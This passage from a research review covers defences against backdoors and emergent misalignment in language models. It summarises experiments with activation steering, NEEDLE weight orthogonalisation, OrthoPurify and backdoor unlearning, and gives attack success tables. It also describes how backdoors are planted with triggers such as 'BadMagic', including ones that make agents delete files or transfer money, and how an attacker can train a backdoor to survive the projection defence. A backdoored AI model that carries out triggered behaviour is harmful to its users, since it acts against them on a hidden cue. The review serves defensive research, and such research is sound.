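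The evidence on emergent misalignment is weaker. Both defences reduced it to zero in two larger models, but the rates without a defence were only 1.4% and 2.6%, and the test had eight questions. One commenter objected that differences this small might depend on a few of the questions. The choice of direction also mattered, since a sycophancy direction derived from prompts unrelated to the task did worse than inoculation prompting.

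### Traces of narrow training

Steering and ablation both depend on finding a suitable direction, which may be easier in researchers' test models than in realistic ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, including some with emergent misalignment. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Even on unrelated texts, this difference revealed what the model had learned. When they added it to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with investment tips.

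An AI agent that could see these differences and ask each model five questions identified the general purpose of 91% of the models. An agent that couldn't see the differences identified 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces.

Mixing in other data mostly removed the traces. Minder and colleagues trained three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts and added varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With two web texts per document, steering with the difference had almost no recognisable effect. The traces faded fastest in Llama 3.2 1B, but that model also learned the false facts less well.

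In steering experiments on misaligned models, Gulati and Raval, and also Syed, computed a vector by subtracting the original model's activations from those of a model fine-tuned only on bad data. If the bad examples were a small part of a varied dataset, the same subtraction might give a much weaker vector, mixed with everything else the model had learned. Published results may therefore overstate how easily a developer could find a useful direction in a real model.

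The mixing experiments used false facts rather than misalignment, and measured traces in unrelated text. Mixing might have less effect on a direction estimated from a model's own misaligned answers. Still, a developer who mixes in benign data may have trouble finding a direction to ablate if some misalignment remains. A direction from a trial run on the bad data alone might not work in the final model.

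## Backdoors: clean fine-tuning against removing the trigger's direction

It can be hard to find a misalignment direction in a model trained on varied data. With a backdoor, anyone who knows the trigger can find the direction more easily by running the same prompts with and without the trigger and comparing the activations. Removing this direction from the weights eliminated some backdoors that fine-tuning on clean data barely affected. However, knowing the trigger also makes benign fine-tuning much more effective, because the defender can include the trigger in the training examples.

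### Why clean data can miss a backdoor

Emergent misalignment shows up in ordinary answers, so training on good answers corrects it directly. But a model with a well-made backdoor already answers ordinary prompts normally, so training on clean examples has little to correct, and the loss does not measure what the model does when the trigger appears.

Suppose a weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx. Under plain gradient descent, each clean example changes W by −ηgxᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output and η is the learning rate. If the trigger adds a vector t to the input, training on clean inputs xᵢ changes the matrix's response to t by

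−η Σ gᵢ(xᵢ·t)

The clean inputs (2, 0) and (3, 0) both have a dot product of 0 with the trigger direction t = (0, 1), so fine-tuning on them doesn't change the response to the trigger. Real inputs usually overlap a little with the trigger, so clean training sometimes weakens a backdoor by accident.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes an extreme case in image and speech networks, where some neurons respond to the trigger but stay at zero on clean inputs, so clean fine-tuning produces no gradient to change their weights. Fine-tuning on clean data eliminated a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses. But it reduced the success rate of a speech backdoor only from 77% to 43.5%, and that of a traffic-sign backdoor only from 99.1% to 92.1%. Deleting the neurons least active on clean data, then fine-tuning, reduced these rates to 2.0% and 28.8%. *Backdoor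 Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) similarly found that clean fine-tuning often fails to move a model out of the region of weight space where the backdoor works.

For language models, the best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024). According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), *Sleeper Agents* showed that some backdoors persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

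In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, each with a trigger of three unusual words, then trained the model for 20 steps on about 20,000 passages of web text. Training on ordinary text left the backdoors intact. When the researchers inserted one of the triggers into 1% of the passages (about 200) and kept the original continuations, the model learned to ignore that trigger. The coding prompts that bring back misalignment after benign training are a milder example of triggers that survive fine-tuning on ordinary text.

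### How NEEDLE edits the weights

Kim and colleagues remove backdoors without further training, using a form of weight orthogonalisation they call NEEDLE. They take 100 prompts, add the trigger to a copy of each, and compute the difference in mean activation between the two sets over all the tokens of the model's answers. They centre this direction much as Dang and Ngo do, using the average activation for ordinary answers, and rescale it to a unit vector b.

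Averaging over the whole answer was important. Kim and colleagues also estimated the direction at the last token of the prompt, which is often enough for refusal. Removing that direction from a Gemma model left the attack success rate at 100%, while removing the direction averaged over the answer reduced it to 5.5%.

Removing b can weaken refusals, because the two kinds of direction overlap. NEEDLE therefore protects a four-dimensional refusal subspace, estimated from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. One dimension is the mean difference between refusing and answering, and the other three are the main ways in which the pairs vary around that mean. If the columns of R span this subspace, the edit to each output matrix is

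W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb

The vector u is the part of b orthogonal to the refusal subspace. Changing W only along u leaves W's output in the refusal subspace unchanged, and dividing by ‖u‖² scales the change to cancel the whole component along b.

The earlier example had a column (3, 1) and a direction b = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose there is also a single refusal direction r = (1, 0). Ordinary orthogonalisation turns the column into (1.44, −1.08), which reduces its refusal component from 3 to 1.44. In NEEDLE, u = (0, 0.8) and the column becomes (3, −2.25), which also has no component along b but keeps its refusal component of 3. Protecting refusal makes the edit larger, with a length of 3.25 instead of 2.6, and the more b overlaps with refusal, the larger the edit has to be.

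Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 in order, because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next. After each edit, they rerun the model and measure how far its activations have drifted within the refusal subspace. Then they fit a small correction to the layer's perceptron output matrix that restores the refusal components without writing along b.

### NEEDLE compared with fine-tuning

The tests used Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, each with six backdoors. Each backdoor paired one of two triggers, the word "BadMagic" or a line stating the current year, with one of three behaviours: replying "You are stupid!", refusing a harmless request or inserting a fake API key into code. Clean fine-tuning used 100 Alpaca examples, repeated five times. Trigger-inserted fine-tuning used the same examples but added the trigger to every prompt, leaving the answers unchanged.

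| Model and defence | Attack success | Change in capability | Change in harmful responses | Output shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 99.5% | – | – | – |
| Gemma, clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | +0.8% | +1.4 points | 0.54 |
| Gemma, trigger-inserted | 29.4% | +0.7% | +6.0 points | 0.50 |
| Gemma, NEEDLE | 1.7% | −0.5% | +4.0 points | 0.03 |
| Qwen, none | 99.1% | – | – | – |
| Qwen, clean fine-tuning | 65.4% | +2.0% | −2.4 points | 0.57 |
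| Qwen, trigger-inserted | 29.6% | +1.9% | +3.4 points | 0.55 |
| Qwen, NEEDLE | 5.0% | −0.7% | −3.7 points | 0.11 |

Capability is the relative change in scores on a set of benchmarks, and output shift is the KL divergence from the backdoored model on prompts without the trigger. NEEDLE shifted output far less than fine-tuning did. Capability rose slightly after both kinds of fine-tuning, so a larger shift isn't necessarily damage.

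The averages hide large differences between backdoors. The next table gives the range of attack success rates over both models and both triggers.

| Backdoor | Clean fine-tuning | Trigger-inserted | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0–22.5% | 0–1% | 0.5–3% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 92–100% | 0.5% | 0–15.5% |
| API key in code | 95–99% | 84–91.5% | 0% |

Trigger-inserted fine-tuning nearly eliminated the insult and refusal backdoors, and did slightly better than NEEDLE on most of them. It failed badly on the API-key backdoor, probably because it added the trigger to general instructions. That backdoor requires both the trigger and a coding request, and the attacker's data had already taught the model to answer other requests normally even with the trigger present. The examples therefore gave training almost nothing to correct, just as clean data does.

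The comparison on this backdoor favours NEEDLE because its direction came from coding prompts. Kim and colleagues did not try fine-tuning on coding requests that contained the trigger, paired with clean code. A defender who knows the trigger can provoke the backdoor, see what it does and write such examples. Without that test, NEEDLE's perfect score on code is weak evidence that removing a direction works better than fine-tuning on well-chosen benign data.

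The case for NEEDLE is stronger on safety. On the refusal backdoors, trigger-inserted fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, while NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9. Part of both increases may come from removing the backdoor, since a model that refuses too much also gives fewer harmful answers. Cao and colleagues also found that training on Alpaca tends to weaken refusals, so the choice of dataset probably made fine-tuning look worse. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the repair data might reduce the increase from fine-tuning.

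NEEDLE's average safety improvement on Qwen is misleading because it comes mainly from one insult backdoor, where harmful responses fell from 57.0% to 28.5%. Across the other five backdoors, harmful responses rose by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

### What happens without protecting refusals

Kim and colleagues measured how much the protection helps by removing it in stages. They used the Gemma model in which "BadMagic" triggers the insult. Before any edit, this model gave harmful responses to 47.5% of 749 harmful prompts.

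| Edit | Attack success | Rise in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor direction removed, no protection | 5.5% | 14.01 points |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 11.62 points |
| Four directions protected, all layers edited at once | 3.0% | 7.10 points |
| Four directions protected, layers edited in order | 3.0% | 5.83 points |

Most of the improvement came from protecting four directions instead of one. The last step prevented about ten harmful answers out of 749, which could be noise in a single model. On Qwen, the unprotected edit raised the rate of harmful responses by 12.8 points and the full method raised it by 4.0, so the problem isn't specific to Gemma.

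Removing the insult backdoor weakens refusals, probably because its direction overlaps with the four-dimensional refusal subspace. Their cosine similarity is 0.40 in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen, compared with 0.11 and 0.29 for the main refusal direction alone. The API key direction has a similarity below 0.2 with the subspace, and NEEDLE had almost no effect on harmful responses from Gemma with this backdoor. For the refusal backdoor, the similarity reaches 0.62 in Gemma and 0.86 in Qwen, where protecting the subspace makes the edit about twice as large. This overlap probably explains why NEEDLE did worst on Qwen's refusal backdoors.

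The extra refusal directions also affect behaviour. Ablating the main refusal direction at one middle layer of Gemma lowered the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 95% to 48%, and ablating all four directions lowered it to 18%. Random changes of the same size as the four-direction ablation left the refusal rate at 56 to 81%. This is better evidence for several refusal directions than García-Ferrero and colleagues had, though Arditi and colleagues needed only one direction when they ablated it at every layer.

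NEEDLE may also work on larger models and on models backdoored with full fine-tuning. It reduced the insult backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.5% in a 12B Gemma, and to 5% and 2% in fully fine-tuned 4B models. But Kim and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor returns after further training, so it is unclear whether the edit removes backdoors or only suppresses them.

### Finding the backdoor in the weight update

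A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use NEEDLE or insert the trigger into benign data. Kim and colleagues also tested two existing defences that don't need the trigger. BD-VAX, which compares clean and deliberately backdoored copies of the model and then fine-tunes it, left average attack success at 38% on Gemma and 28% on Qwen. CROW, which fine-tunes the model to keep its activations consistent between layers, reduced attack success to 5% on Gemma but only to 63% on Qwen. On Gemma, CROW also reduced the model's capability by 15% and raised harmful responses by 20 points.

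*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes OrthoPurify, which also works without the trigger. It looks for directions in the weight update, the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, so the defender needs the original weights. The defender briefly fine-tunes a copy of those weights on clean examples to see which directions a harmless update would use. In the main experiments, eight steps on 64 examples were enough.

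For each weight matrix, the method takes the ten main input directions of the suspect update and of the harmless one. It selects those in the suspect update that lie more than 50° from the harmless subspace. If these directions form the columns of D and the suspect update is ΔW, the repaired matrix is

W′ = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

Since D multiplies ΔW from the right, the repair cancels the update's response to particular inputs, whereas NEEDLE limits what a matrix can output. Clean fine-tuning fails to correct the response to inputs that clean examples seldom contain. Clean fine-tuning and three other defences left at least 93% of the update's squared size along the selected directions, while the projection left at most 17%.

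Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on writing captions and answering questions about images. They fine-tuned only the adapter that passes image features to the language model, using 3,000 examples. A visual trigger made the model output "you have been hacked lol". For comparison, they ran clean fine-tuning for two passes over 1,000 examples. The table shows one setting where clean fine-tuning left most backdoors in place and another where it badly damaged the model.

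| Attack | LLaVA captions: attack success after clean fine-tuning | Qwen questions: attack success after clean fine-tuning | Qwen score before → after clean fine-tuning | Qwen score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 98.44% | 7.23% | 84.24 → 58.01 | 79.95 |
| Faint overlaid image | 93.16% | 0.20% | 83.56 → 8.66 | 86.00 |
| Slight warping | 96.29% | 0% | 84.86 → 36.65 | 84.57 |
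| Hidden string | 83.59% | 0% | 83.07 → 64.97 | 84.77 |
| TrojVLM | 96.09% | 0% | 83.72 → 37.30 | 81.25 |
| VLOOD | 28.32% | 93.95% | 85.29 → 85.68 | 84.57 |

(TrojVLM and VLOOD insert the phrase into an otherwise normal answer.)

In the Qwen setting, clean fine-tuning reduced attack success only where it also lowered the model's score by 18 to 75 points. It may have damaged the adapter too much for it to still carry the trigger. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout. A lower one might have preserved more of the model's ability, but perhaps also more of the backdoor.

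The projection reduced attack success to 0% for all six attacks on both models and both tasks. It usually lowered performance only slightly, but LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 70.18 to 61.39 for one attack. The projection also takes less GPU time than clean fine-tuning. For one backdoor in LLaVA, it took 46 seconds, compared with about 25 minutes for fine-tuning.

A well-matched control supports the choice of directions. When Yang and colleagues instead removed the same number of directions at random from the ten main ones in LLaVA's updates, average attack success remained between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack. Removing the directions most similar to the harmless update failed to eliminate four of the six backdoors, even though it removed more of the update. The backdoor needs the selected directions but also relies on the rest of the update, since an update containing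 only those directions produced a low attack success rate.

The method also reduced two caption backdoors to 0% when the reference was trained on questions instead of captions, although some mismatched references lowered caption quality by about 8%. The projection lowered the score of only one of four models without a backdoor, from 71.03 to 66.93. A developer could therefore use it as a precaution, provided they check the model's performance afterwards.

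An attacker who knows the method can make it fail at its default setting. Yang and colleagues trained backdoors with a penalty on updates outside the harmless subspace, and attack success stayed above 91% after the projection. Lowering the angle threshold from 50° to 20° brought attack success back to 0%, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell that the first attempt failed. Yang and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold that preserves performance on clean data.

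Some evidence suggests that the projection removes more of the backdoor than pruning does. When retrained on poisoned examples, the pruned models regained high attack success with as few as 50, while the projected models regained it much more slowly. This test did not include clean fine-tuning.

These results come from visual triggers, so they may not carry over to text. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a related method for language models. The method builds typical backdoor updates from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then finds the layers where a suspect update resembles them and suppresses only the matching components. In tests on two instruction-tuned models, it balanced removing backdoors and preserving performance better than six other defences.

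### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken others

Benign data that contains one trigger can also weaken backdoors with other triggers. Bouger and colleagues found that teaching the eight-backdoor Llama model to ignore a trigger for German text also suppressed a backdoor that switched its output to French. Unlearning the backdoors that changed text to upper or lower case also suppressed the French backdoor.

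The transfer was far from complete, as two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. To see why, Bouger and colleagues measured how each removal changed the model's activations on prompts containing a given trigger. They compared these changes with those from removing that trigger's backdoor directly. The more similar the changes, the lower the remaining attack success, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in this model. A defender can't calculate this similarity for an unknown trigger, because doing so requires prompts that contain the trigger.

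The triggers were also unusually alike. All eight were sequences of three rare words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. But this pair was not among those with the strongest transfer before the change, so the test is weak evidence of how much the trigger's form matters.

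Huang and colleagues tried to use this transfer to defend AI agents that use tools. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it delete files, transfer money or take other harmful actions. Then, acting as a defender who doesn't know the original backdoor, they installed a second one and trained the model to ignore the second trigger. Installing the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In other cases the original survived, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action.

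The unlearning step removed most of the remaining backdoors. When the training examples showed the model completing the user's task despite the trigger, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they showed the model acknowledging the trigger and declining to act on it, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The method also worked fairly well on models with several backdoors. If the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained against it, the other backdoors' success rates fell below 5% in 52 of 60 measurements.

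A model can take fewer harmful actions and still remember the trigger. Models that had learned to acknowledge the second trigger and decline still recognised it every time. One model that had learned to ignore the second trigger answered normally again, but its middle layers still showed traces of the original trigger. Unlearning may therefore suppress a backdoor without fully removing it, and a defender who doesn't know the original trigger has no direct way to check.
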